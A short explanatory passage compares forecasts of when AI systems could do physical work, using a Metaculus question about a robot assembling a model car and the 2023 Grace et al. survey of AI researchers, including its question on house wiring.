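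A question on the forecasting website Metaculus covers a physical task more directly. To count as the "first general AI system", a system must, among other things, be able to control a robot to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. In July 2026 the forecasters' median date for such a system was October 2032, compared with August 2028 for a "weakly general" system, which needs no robot. The four-year gap reflects more than the difficulty of physical work, because the "first general" system must also pass harder tests of conversation and knowledge.

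A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, gives later dates, which depend heavily on the wording of the question. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead when machines could fully take over every occupation, they put the 50% date at 2116. The two dates should be much closer together, because an occupation consists of tasks.

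Both questions are also too broad to show what the researchers thought about robots. The same survey asked when a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house. The researchers thought it would take more than ten years to reach an even chance of this, longer than for most of the other tasks listed. That question is more useful for judging physical ability because the job has many steps, the site is different every time, and an inspector can check the result.
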